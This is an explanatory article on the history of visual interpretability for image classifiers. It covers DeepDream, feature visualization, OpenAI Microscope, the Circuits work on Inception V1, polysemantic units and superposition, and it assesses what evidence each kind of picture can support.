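# Visualization hype in early neural network interpretability: DeepDream, OpenAI Microscope, "Halle Berry" neurons and saliency maps

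## The pictures, and the kinds of evidence that could support them

Neural network interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Between 2015 and 2021, much of the field's work was on networks that label photographs, and its best-known products were pictures: landscapes filled with dog faces and pagodas, synthetic images meant to show what each part of a network detects, and heat maps marking the pixels that mattered for a label.

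It is easy to read too much into such pictures. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) warned that an evocative graphic can give viewers a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful to what it depicts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still names both the heat maps and the synthetic images as methods whose output can have compelling structure but only a weak tie to the network's computation. How far to trust a picture depends on the claim it is used to support and on the other evidence for that claim.

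### An image classifier and its parts

An image classifier is a function from pixels to labels. Most of the famous pictures come from Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced this network, which was built for that year's ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the competition supplied about 1.2 million of them for training, sorted into 1,000 classes, some as similar as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". The network takes 150,528 numbers as input, three color values for each pixel of a 224-by-224 image, and outputs 1,000 scores, one per class. A single copy of the network, using one crop per image, left the correct label out of its top five 10.07% of the time. Averaging seven copies over 144 crops per image reduced that error to 6.67% and won the competition.

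Between input and output lie 22 layers with adjustable weights. A layer consists of units, and each unit does something simple. It takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output *a* is the unit's activation. Most layers of an image network apply the same weights at every position in the image, so one set of weights produces a grid of activations, called a channel. A layer midway through Inception V1 has 512 channels, each a 14-by-14 grid. "Unit" can mean a single neuron or a whole channel, and many authors write "neuron" for both.

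Training adjusts Inception V1's roughly 6.8 million weights little by little until the network labels images correctly. Because nobody sets the weights by hand, nobody decides what a given unit will respond to, and anyone who wants to know has to find out after training.

Training uses gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes that show how fast the quantity of interest would rise as each number one could change increases. For example, a toy unit with activation max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) has an activation of 2 and a gradient of (3, −1) when both inputs equal 1. Raising x₁ by 0.1 increases the activation to 2.3, while raising x₂ by 0.1 instead lowers it to 1.9. In a deep network the slopes vary with the input, so a gradient is reliable only near the input where it was computed. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one pass by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the output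 back towards the input.

Training uses the slopes of the network's error with respect to its weights to adjust the weights, while the images stay fixed. To make the pictures, researchers hold the weights fixed and compute slopes with respect to the pixels.

### Two families of picture

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used pixel gradients to make two kinds of picture. For the first, they started from an empty image and changed its pixels step by step to raise the network's score for a class. The result represented the class in general rather than any particular photograph. For the second, they took a real photograph, computed the gradient of the class score once, and shaded each pixel by the size of the gradient there. The resulting map showed where small changes to the photograph would move the score most.

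The synthetic kind grew into feature visualization. Activation maximization changes an input step by step to raise a chosen unit's activation, and the resulting image is called a feature visualization. Constraints are usually added to make the image look natural. The target can be a neuron, a channel, a class score or, in DeepDream, an entire layer. Researchers often print the synthetic image next to dataset examples, which are real photographs that strongly activate the same unit.

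The shaded pictures are saliency maps. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) distinguish saliency maps, which are meant to explain how a network responds to one individual input, from feature visualizations, which are meant to explain what a unit is sensitive to in general. A saliency map for a photograph of a beagle gives no direct information about the next photograph, whereas a feature visualization is supposed to hold for every photograph, a much broader claim to base on one image.

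Four episodes made these pictures famous, or put them in doubt:

- June 2015. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, published the images that became known as DeepDream.
- 2018. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared saliency maps from trained networks with maps from networks whose weights or training labels they had randomized. Some widely used methods barely reacted to the difference.
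- April 2020. OpenAI released Microscope, a public catalogue of pictures for the units of several much-studied vision networks.
- March 2021. Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, described units in CLIP, an OpenAI vision system, that respond to one theme across photographs, drawings and written words.

### Four claims about one dog unit

Imagine a unit about halfway through an image classifier. A researcher runs activation maximization on it and gets an image crowded with muzzles, dark eyes and fur. The photographs that activate it most strongly are all of dogs. There is nothing far-fetched about such a unit: as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, point out, a network trained on ImageNet has to tell about a hundred kinds of dog apart. The researcher writes "dog detector" under the picture. A reader could take that caption to mean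 any of the following:

- Response: the unit responds to dogs.
- Selectivity: it responds to nothing else.
- Causation: its response is what makes the network label a photograph as a dog.
- Coverage: an account made up of units like this one explains the whole network.

The response claim is the most modest, and pictures come closest to supporting it. Olah and colleagues argue that a feature visualization establishes a causal link, because everything in the image got there by raising the unit's activation. That seems right, but the link is only from the image to the unit, and doesn't show that the unit affects the label the network gives.

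Even so, "dog" may be the wrong word for what the unit responds to. Olah (2020), in the conference slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, discusses a real unit of Inception V1 that fires for dog heads. Olah asks how anyone knows that it doesn't detect snouts, or some fur texture found only on heads, and points to a feature visualization that shows a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head. For another unit, the synthetic image seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads. But *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, reports that when the procedure had to produce several different images for that unit, some of them had no eyes. The photographs that activated the unit included a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur, and fur texture was the better description.

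A subtler problem with the response claim is that the input that maximizes a unit need not look like the inputs it usually responds to. Leavitt and Morcos retell an example from Huszár in which a unit responds to random static. Activation maximization may well produce a plain gray square, because gray is the center of the distribution that static comes from. But in a space with many dimensions, almost every sample of static lies far from that center and looks nothing like the gray square. Similarly, the input that maximizes the dog unit might not look like any dog.

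Calling a unit selective means claiming that other things don't activate it strongly, and one picture is poor evidence for that. Activation maximization looks for an image that activates the unit as much as possible. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) raise the worry that such an image leaves out whatever drives the unit to, say, 70% of its maximum. Some units are not selective. Olah and colleagues describe one in Inception V1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they call such units polysemantic. They also found a car unit in one layer whose signal is spread in the next layer across several units, many of which mainly respond to dogs. The imaginary dog unit could easily be one of those. To find out, a researcher would have to look at photographs that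 activate it moderately as well as those that activate it most, and include plenty without dogs.

Even if the unit responds only to dogs, the layers after it might make little use of it. The direct test of the causal claim is to remove the unit by setting its activation to zero and see which labels change. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports this test for many units and compares the damage with how selective each unit was for one class. In simple networks trained on handwritten digits, the two were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers; in later layers there was no relationship.

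*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirms that removing one unit hardly affects a network's overall accuracy, but finds that it can seriously reduce accuracy on particular classes, so selective units can still be important. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) gives an example from a scene classifier. Removing 4 of the 512 units in one layer cut its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units cut it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%, but accuracy over all scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Removing the dog unit might therefore leave overall accuracy unchanged and still badly hurt accuracy on beagles. Researchers have to decide before the test which output the unit is supposed to affect.

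Even if the dog unit passes every other test, that does not establish coverage, because networks can hold information that no single unit represents. When OpenAI researchers ran their own snapshots through CLIP, it could often recognize San Francisco, and sometimes the neighborhood. They looked for a "San Francisco" unit and did not find one. They guessed that the information sits in some combination of units, where a unit-by-unit inventory would miss it.

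Leavitt and Morcos were already separating claims like this at the time. They listed three assumptions that pictures of single units encourage: that the picture is representative of the unit, that the unit handles a well-defined part of the task, and that the unit is representative of the network. Work on language models now makes similar distinctions. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims into associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case, and hold that evidence for one kind does not justify claims of the next kind. For example, if activations in some layer predict when a chatbot will refuse a request, this shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a finer scale, which separates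 finding the direction that encodes a feature from showing how the network uses it.

### Evidence that could bear on the claims

Eight kinds of evidence come up in the history of these pictures, and they test different things.

- A demonstration, such as a DeepDream image, can show that some input drives a unit or a layer strongly.
- A catalogue provides the same kind of picture for every unit, so readers can check whether the published examples are typical. OpenAI gave this sort of scrutiny as a purpose of Microscope.
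- A single-unit study puts many different stimuli to one unit, and can test both response and selectivity for that unit.
- A randomization experiment tests whether a picture depends on anything the network learned. It is a sanity check: a method that fails is unfit for explaining what the network learned, but one that passes may still mislead.
- A proof can settle what a method is able to reveal about any network that meets stated assumptions, including networks nobody has built.
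- An experiment with people tests whether the pictures help viewers predict what a network will do. Borowski and colleagues, for instance, asked participants which of two photographs would activate a unit more strongly.
- Practical use tests whether a picture improves a job that needs doing anyway, such as finding the fault in a model.
- An intervention changes or removes part of a network or its input and measures what follows. When the part is the unit itself, this is the direct test of the causal claim.

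None of these establishes coverage by itself. To establish it, researchers have to add up how much of the network's behavior the explained parts account for and how much remains unexplained.

It also matters who made the claim. The DeepDream post opened by admitting that researchers understood "surprisingly little" of why some models work and others don't, and offered its technique as a way to get a qualitative sense of how abstract a layer's features are. *Feature Visualization* (2017), Google Research's announcement of the Distill article, went further and said that its researchers could visualize what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes a smaller claim. It compares a feature visualization to a variable name in a computer program, and the visualization is not meant to capture everything a neuron does.

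The press was not always more careless than the researchers. The Next Web (2020) praised Microscope for its "sheer exuberance of color and beauty", which is a claim about looks. Fortune (2021) quoted Gabriel Goh, who led the CLIP work, saying that the findings were "maybe evidence" that neural networks are "not as incomprehensible as we might think". Fortune also reported that many of CLIP's units fired for several different categories. Anyone alleging hype therefore has to specify who made the claim, and the researchers' and the press's claims need separate checking in each episode.

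## Demonstrations by image synthesis: DeepDream and feature visualization

DeepDream is a variant of activation maximization, a procedure introduced six years before Google's 2015 post. The feature visualizations of 2017 come from the same procedure with more elaborate constraints.

### Activation maximization, step by step

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave activation maximization its name. They worked with small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images only 12 pixels square. Holding the weights θ fixed, they looked for the input *x* that makes the activation *h* of a chosen unit as large as possible:

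x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the input (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) and ρ is a fixed number. Without some limit of this kind the problem may have no answer, because turning up the contrast of an image can keep raising the activation forever. The search goes as follows:

1. Fill the image with random pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels.
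3. Move the pixels a small step in the direction of the gradient.
4. Rescale the image to the average length of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation barely rises.

A unit with only two input pixels illustrates this. Suppose it computes x₁ + 3x₂ and every input must have length 1. The gradient is (1, 3) everywhere. Starting from (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 3.00, a step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (0.7, 1.1). Rescaling this to length 1 gives (0.54, 0.84), with an activation of 3.07. The next step reaches 3.11. The process ends at (0.32, 0.95) with an activation of 3.16, the highest possible for an input of length 1. The second pixel is then three times as bright as the first, matching the ratio of their weights, so the picture represents this unit accurately.

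Units deep in a network are not linear, so a search for the input that most excites one can get stuck at a local maximum. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran the search from nine random starting points per unit and were surprised that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it was made for. But when they enlarged the patches to 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer ended in similar patterns. They thought it might be unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images grew, but hoped that convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across the image, would do better.

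Simonyan and colleagues used a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They penalized the length of the image *I* rather than fixing it, maximizing S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S is the score for one class and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used the raw score rather than the probability because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of all the other classes fall, even if the image looks no more like the class.

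### From noise to recognizable pictures

In a large image network, activation maximization without further constraints usually produces noise. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, gives the example of an image that strongly activates the "bell pepper" output of the classifier CaffeNet. CaffeNet labels the image a bell pepper, but a person can't recognize anything in it.

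The search was set up only to raise an activation, and very few of the possible arrangements of pixels look like photographs. Thousands of tiny changes, each with almost no effect alone, can add up to a large activation. If the search starts from a photograph of a school bus, it can end at a nearly identical image that the network labels "ostrich", known as an adversarial example. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the noise to the network's architecture, because many layers skip positions or merge neighboring ones, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The paper adds that the cause of the noise was not fully understood.

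The simplest remedy is to make the image smoother by penalizing differences between neighboring pixels or blurring the image a little at every step. This suppresses the noise, but it also suppresses real edges, which are sharp differences too.

Another remedy is to move the image slightly before each step. A small shift disrupts noise that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place, but it doesn't disrupt a shape such as a dog's snout. For most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, the researchers took 2,560 steps. At every step they padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. They also adjusted waves of different frequencies instead of single pixels, with the waves scaled to have equal energy and the colors expressed in coordinates chosen from the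 statistics of the training images. They could not tell whether this change only speeds up the optimization or also affects which picture it produces.

The strongest constraint is a learned prior, a second model trained on real images. The search might then run over the settings of an image generator, so every candidate already looks fairly natural. This gives the most photorealistic results, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior.

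Researchers still use the 2017 recipe. *Probing the Probes* (2025) makes images for directions in a network's activations that stand for concepts such as "boat". It reports that plain optimization often produces high-frequency artifacts, so it adopts the recipe's random transformations. *SALVE* (2025) combines similar transformations with penalties on large pixel values and on roughness. It uses them to make images for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

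Much of this progress was in how the pictures looked. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced new constraints because earlier versions had produced less recognizable images. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) explains that such constraints are meant to make the results look as much as possible like real-world images. That is a sensible aim, since people learn little from images that look like noise, but making pictures recognizable does not show that they are accurate.

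### How much of the picture comes from the constraint?

The two-pixel unit illustrates the problem. If smoothness is taken to its extreme, the two pixels must be equal, and the best input of length 1 becomes (0.71, 0.71). Its activation is 2.83, which is 89% of the unconstrained maximum, but the image has no contrast. Anyone looking at it would conclude that the unit responds to even brightness and would miss its most distinctive property, the much greater weight on the second pixel, and the high activation would not reveal the mistake.

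A milder constraint distorts the result less. If the search maximizes the activation minus (x₁ − x₂)², the best input is about (0.55, 0.84), which keeps 97% of the activation and a little under half of the contrast.

A picture that strongly activates a unit can still be a poor description of it. But when a dog's muzzle appears under a rule that neighboring pixels should be similar, the muzzle very likely comes from what the network learned, because the rule contains no information about dogs. A generator trained on photographs does contain that information, so a muzzle in an image made with one could come from the generator instead.

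However, even a rule that mentions no objects can add content. To get several different pictures of one unit, *Feature Visualization* adds a term that rewards differences between them. The article warns that this term can make unrelated things appear, such as eyes. This matters for a unit like the fur detector described earlier, where missing eyes were the clue to what it detected.

The architecture may contribute as well. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) reports that an untrained network with random weights could reproduce the textures of given images well. It concludes that if a visualization works equally well without training, it explains the architecture rather than what the network learned. However, the experiments had a real image to match, while activation maximization has none, so the results don't show that an untrained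 network would produce dog faces.

In 2026 there is still no agreed way to set the balance. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, list artifacts of the constraints among the biases of activation maximization, and treat the choice as a trade-off between staying close to natural images and strongly activating the unit. In place of one best image they propose drawing many from the distribution

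q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is how likely an image is to occur naturally, s(x) is the activation and β sets how much activation counts. At β = 0 the samples are ordinary images that carry no information about the unit, and as β grows they shift toward images that excite it. For any required average activation, Zhou and colleagues prove that some β gives the distribution closest to natural images. Someone still has to choose the required activation. And because they draw the samples with an image generator, the pictures still depend partly on what that generator learned.

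### How DeepDream works

Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google engineer in Zurich, wrote the first version of DeepDream one night in May 2015. He told Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, that he had been trying to get a classifier to add detail to a real picture. The detail it added was not what he had expected.

Unlike ordinary activation maximization, DeepDream starts from a photograph and raises the activations of a whole layer. *Feature Visualization* gives the objective as the sum of the layer's squared activations. The slope of a² is 2a, so a unit with an activation of 2 has four times as much weight in the pixel update as a unit with an activation of 0.5. The features that the layer already detects most strongly therefore grow fastest. If part of a cloud slightly excites units that respond to birds, the first step makes that part more birdlike,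 which makes those units more active, so the next step changes the image more in the same direction.

The code processes the image at several sizes, from smallest to largest. Jovian's copy of Google's notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, defaults to a layer midway through the network and four sizes, each 1.4 times the last, with ten steps at each size. The code shifts the image at random before each step and shifts it back afterwards. TensorFlow's tutorial *DeepDream* uses the average activation instead of the squares, but it also works from small to large, so that patterns formed in the small image gain finer detail in the larger ones. To make the endless zooms, the researchers repeatedly ran the procedure on its own output, enlarging the image slightly each time.

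The resulting image depends on the chosen layer and the starting photograph. Early layers produce strokes and simple ornamental patterns, while later ones produce eyes, faces or whole animals. Mordvintsev and colleagues noticed that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects.

The animals came from the training data. The post explained that the network had been trained mostly on pictures of animals, and Mordvintsev told Bailey that 120 of ImageNet's categories are breeds of dog. In a rough experimental check, the same procedure produced buildings and landscapes when the researchers used a network trained on MIT's Places database of scenes. The artist Mario Klingemann trained a network on album covers, with skulls as one of the categories, and it tended to turn faces into skulls. These comparisons are good evidence that the objects in DeepDream images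 reflect the network's training data.

### The dumbbell and the arm

The Google post also presented its pictures as a way to check that a network has learned the right features. A network should learn, for example, that a fork needs a handle and two to four tines but can be any color. According to the post, visualizing the network's version of a fork "can help" with this check. To make these class pictures, the Google team started from noise and required the image to have statistics like those of natural images.

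The researchers gave the dumbbell as an example of a failure. The images made for that class contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. They concluded that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell" and guessed at the cause: "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it." They added, "Visualization can help us correct these kinds of training mishaps."

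The pictures are decent evidence that arm-like shapes raise the dumbbell score, but they don't show how much the score depends on them. If the first pixel of the earlier two-pixel unit stands for the arm and the second for the dumbbell, the best input contains both, but the dumbbell alone, (0, 1), has an activation of 3.00, which is 95% of the maximum. A network like that would recognize a dumbbell on the floor almost as easily as one in somebody's hand, while a network that relied heavily on arms might miss the one on the floor. Activation maximization would put an arm in the picture for both networks.

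Testing the network on ordinary photographs of dumbbells on racks and of bent arms holding nothing could distinguish these cases. Testing the guess about the cause would require counting the arms in the training photographs. The claim about correction would take the most work to test, because it would require adding photographs without arms, retraining the network and measuring whether the errors go away. The post describes none of these tests. It says that visualization *can* help, which is a reasonable hope, but doesn't say that Google had corrected anything.

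### Art, apps and talk of dreams

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released the code in *DeepDream* on July 1, two weeks after the first post. They wrote that the process had given some insight into classification and also "generated some beautiful art". Users could supply a picture, choose the layers, number of repetitions and amount of zoom, and share the results under the tag #deepdream. Programmers soon rewrote the code for other languages and software packages, as Google Research's *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence* recounts, and apps let people who couldn't program use it. In February 2016, a San Francisco show auctioned 29 works. Brueck (2016) reported in Fortune that the most expensive went for as much as $8,000, and Gray Area, the arts organization that ran the show with Google, put the total at almost $98,000.

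DeepDream deserved its reception as art, but the accounts of what it revealed about neural networks were less reliable. They include two news stories, Popular Science's *These Are What the Google Artificial Intelligence’s Dreams Look Like* and Digital Trends' *Google Inceptionism may be cooler than the real thing*, and a December 2015 essay by the philosopher Andy Clark in *Imaging Deep Learning*.

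| Subject | What the Google researchers wrote | What others wrote |
|---|---|---|
| The dumbbell | Visualization "can help" correct such failures | The finding "helped refine" Google's image processing (Popular Science) |
| Prospects | The techniques help with understanding classification, improving architectures and checking training; they might become a tool for artists | Google believes the implications are "limitless" (Digital Trends) |
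| Layers | The technique gives a "qualitative sense" of a layer's level of abstraction | It helps show what networks "rely upon layer-by-layer" (Clark) |
| Pictures grown from noise | A caption calls them neural net "dreams", in quotation marks | They are "completely original representations of a computer's mind" (Popular Science) |

The change in the first row is the most serious because it presents a possible use as one already achieved. Clark's change is easier to miss. He makes a causal claim about what the network relies on in normal operation, which amplifying a layer does not test. Clark also called the technique "neuroimaging for the artificial brain", but a brain scan records activity while somebody performs a task, and DeepDream changes the input until the activity is unusually high.

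Google's researchers themselves used the word "dreams", and they ended their post by wondering whether the technique might shed a little light on the roots of creativity. Hackaday (2015) took up that idea, asking whether Google had "unlocked the mind’s creative process" or whether this was just a neat way to make computer-generated pictures. Years later, in *DeepDream*, an excerpt from a book on art made with computers, Miller was still asking whether Mordvintsev had found a way into the machine's unconscious. Some of the coverage was more careful. A writer for the digital art organization Rhizome wondered why there were dogs everywhere, followed a Reddit thread to the dataset, and found that the 2012 ImageNet competition had included a special task on 120 kinds of dog.

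### Exciting a network and explaining its labels

The demonstrations established that a network trained only to tell classes apart holds a good deal of information about what members of those classes look like, which was surprising at the time. A search with fairly simple constraints could use that information to produce a recognizable image of a banana or starfish.

These demonstrations tell us much less about how a network labels an ordinary photograph. DeepDream doesn't use the label and amplifies a whole layer's activations at once, so the resulting image doesn't show which units would have decided the label. It also hides how strong each response was at the start. A bird that fills a cloud in the finished picture may have started as an activation too weak to affect the label, and the picture would look much the same if that activation had been strong.

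Feature visualizations of single units avoid the mixing but still show extremes. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) compares them to superstimuli in animal behavior research, which are simplified inputs unlike anything in normal experience that provoke an unusually intense response. Geirhos and colleagues later checked how a standard network processes such images and proved limits on what can be learned about a unit from its maximum. They recommend using feature visualization to explore hypotheses, not to confirm them.

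A meaningful-looking picture also does not show that a unit is a natural part of how the network works. *Feature Visualization* reported that pictures made for random combinations of units often seemed interpretable too, though less often than those for single units. The paper said that feature visualization alone would never give "a completely satisfactory understanding". Mordvintsev told Bailey that after three years of research, he could not say that he understood how it worked.

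The method is easier to justify when researchers want to know only what excites a unit or brain region. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) uses networks fitted to brain recordings to design images meant to activate chosen regions of the human visual system, following earlier work on a visual area in macaques. Researchers can then show the images to a person in a scanner and measure whether the response increases.

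## Catalogues of neurons: OpenAI Microscope and the dispute over how many are legible

Google's researchers chose which DeepDream images to publish, and readers could not tell how typical those images were. OpenAI Microscope, a website that opened in April 2020, removed most of that choice by including a page for every unit in the main layers of several vision networks, whether or not the unit's images made sense.

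### What Microscope held

OpenAI said the site covered "every significant layer and neuron" of its networks. The announcement gives the number of networks as eight in one place and nine in another, which is probably why InfoQ reported eight and VentureBeat nine. The networks included AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition; a version of AlexNet trained on the Places photographs of scenes; Inception V1; and ResNet v2, a later and deeper design.

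Visitors to OpenAI Microscope picked a location in a network and then a kind of picture to view. According to InfoQ, the choices included feature visualizations, dataset examples, and plots of how strongly units respond to families of synthetic images. VentureBeat reported that the collection contained millions of images.

OpenAI gave practical reasons for the Microscope. Anyone could already make these pictures with Lucid, a free software library, but doing so was tedious, and covering a whole network could take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. With the pictures already made, looking up a unit took seconds instead of minutes. OpenAI said this speed had helped its researchers find unexpected units, such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine texture on one side meets a smooth area on the other. Each unit also had its own link, so people arguing about a unit could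 be sure they meant the same one. In text from the site quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI named the main value as "persistent, shared artifacts" for the long-term comparison of networks.

The Next Web instead wrote that "the real sell here is how dazzling the images are." The article compared one network's pictures to Paris and another's to a stained-glass aquarium, and its subtitle asked whether this was what machines see when they dream. It also predicted that the pictures would help researchers trace a network's decisions backwards. OpenAI had promised less than that, and a page about one unit doesn't show what the network did with any particular photograph.

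OpenAI planned to add more networks, and in 2021 it added CLIP.

### What a complete catalogue adds

Inception V1's last layer before the labels has 1,024 channels. If people could make sense of the pictures for only 5% of them, that would still be 51 channels, enough to fill an article with convincing examples, and readers wouldn't know that the other 973 were unintelligible. With a catalogue, readers can open twenty pages at random and check how many make sense to them.

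A catalogue also makes individual claims easier to check. OpenAI gave the example of a researcher claiming that unit 447 in layer 4c of Inception V1 is a car detector, built from a wheel detector (unit 373 in layer 4b) and a window detector (unit 237 in 4b). A skeptic can open the three pages and see whether the pictures show cars, wheels and windows. If the photographs on the "wheel" page showed mostly plates and clocks, that would be evidence against the claim.

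The "built from" part of the claim is harder to check because it concerns the weights between the units, which none of the kinds of picture InfoQ lists shows. To test it, the skeptic would have to download the network, read the weights, and preferably switch off the wheel unit to see whether the car unit responds less.

More importantly, Microscope didn't test whether a unit's pictures predict its behavior. In such a test, someone would write a description from the pictures, use it to predict the unit's responses to new photographs, and count the errors. The response plots came closest, since they can include images that barely excite the unit. But a plot covers only the family of images that someone thought to draw, and a family of curves would not reveal that a curve unit also responds to, say, keyboards. Because the catalogue was public, anyone could check a description of a unit, but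 the catalogue didn't record how often such descriptions held up.

### The Circuits work and its best case

OpenAI hoped that Microscope would support Circuits, a series of Distill articles that tried to reverse-engineer Inception V1 from its units and the weights between them. The opening article, *Zoom In*, appeared a month before Microscope and made three claims, which it labelled speculative: that features, which correspond to directions in a layer's activations, are the basic units of a network and that people can understand them; that the weights connecting features form understandable circuits; and that similar features and circuits turn up in different networks. A catalogue of several networks is particularly useful for the last claim, because a reader who has seen a curve detector in Inception V1 can look for one in AlexNet. On the series' front page, which Longterm Wiki reproduces,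 readers were asked to treat all of this as "early stage exploratory research".

Curve detectors were the best-tested case. These units, fairly early in the network, respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit preferring a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence for them:

- Images optimized to excite the units show curves.
- The photographs that excite a unit most contain curves at the expected angle. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain rougher curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
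- Drawn curves excite a unit only near its preferred angle, and straight lines and sharp corners don't excite it strongly.
- When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one unit, that unit gradually fell silent and the unit for the next angle took over.
- The incoming weights can be read as a procedure for detecting curves.
- The outgoing weights lead to units for which curves would be useful, such as circle and spiral detectors.
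- The researchers set weights by hand to follow the same procedure, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

The last item is the most impressive, because a wrong account of how the units work probably would not have produced a working copy. The drawn curves and rotations test selectivity, which optimized images cannot do, but Olah and colleagues allowed that some other, rare stimulus might also excite the units. Microscope's pictures supply only the first few kinds of evidence. For the rest, the researchers had to experiment on the network or read its weights, one small family of units at a time.

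Curves are also easy to study, because a researcher can define a curve exactly and draw one at any angle. Making a similar case for a unit deep in the network, such as one that responds to dogs, would take much more work, because nobody can draw every possible dog.

### The cat-and-car unit

After presenting a run of successes, *Zoom In* warned readers that it might be giving them an "overly rosy picture". Its example was unit 55 in layer 4e, the polysemantic unit described earlier, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether these might share some subtle property and decided that they did not, arguing that feature visualization showed the unit responding to a cat's eyes and whiskers, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts.

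*What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes how to test whether a unit that responds to cats and cars is detecting a shared property. If the property were sleekness, the unit should also respond to other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. According to the explainer, researchers ran tests like this on similar units and found that they responded only to cats and cars. Such a test can rule out sleekness, but the cats and cars could still share some other property that nobody had thought of.

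There was also earlier evidence that single neurons can be hard to interpret. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a survey of the idea's history, cites a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues in which single units seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. It also cites work from 2016 and 2020 that found units in vision networks that fired for apparently unrelated things.

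### From mixed units to superposition

The explanation that caught on was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by spreading some features across units that already represent others. *Zoom In* introduced it using the circuit mentioned earlier, in which the signal from the car detector in layer 4c seemed to spread across dog units in the next layer.

A toy network with two units can show how this might work. Suppose one unit responds to spaniels and the other to terriers, and both respond to cars. If every photograph contains just one of the three, the activations are:

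| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 1 | 0 |
| Terrier | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |

A unit in the next layer can recover the car by computing max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1), which is 1 for the car and 0 for either dog. Another can recover the spaniel by computing max(0, u₁ − u₂), so two units can carry three features. The scheme fails when a spaniel and a terrier appear together, because the activations are then (1, 1), the same as for a car. If such photographs are rare, this failure has little effect on the network's performance.

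Linsefors's *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) describes the general version as storing extra features in directions that are almost perpendicular to one another. A large layer has room for many more such directions than it has units. The false car is an example of interference. Linsefors thinks interference would be too great in the neurons of language models, and partly for that reason doubts that they use superposition.

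If superposition is common, a catalogue like Microscope has a serious problem, because its pages are organized by unit while the network's features are spread across units. In the toy network, someone reading the "dog" pages would never find the car feature. Many researchers therefore stopped reading units directly and trained sparse autoencoders to separate the features before interpreting them.

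But polysemantic units don't prove superposition. A network with as many units as features could still mix several features in each unit, for example if one unit computed the sum of two features and another the difference. To show superposition, researchers have to find more features than units. To show that the network uses those features, they also have to find something like the car-reading unit in the toy example.

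### Cammarata's reversal

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and contributed to Microscope. On October 15, 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for the apparent mess in Inception V1. He called the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. He blamed two ordinary problems instead: faults in the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and weak visualization tools, which made those layers look more incoherent than they were.

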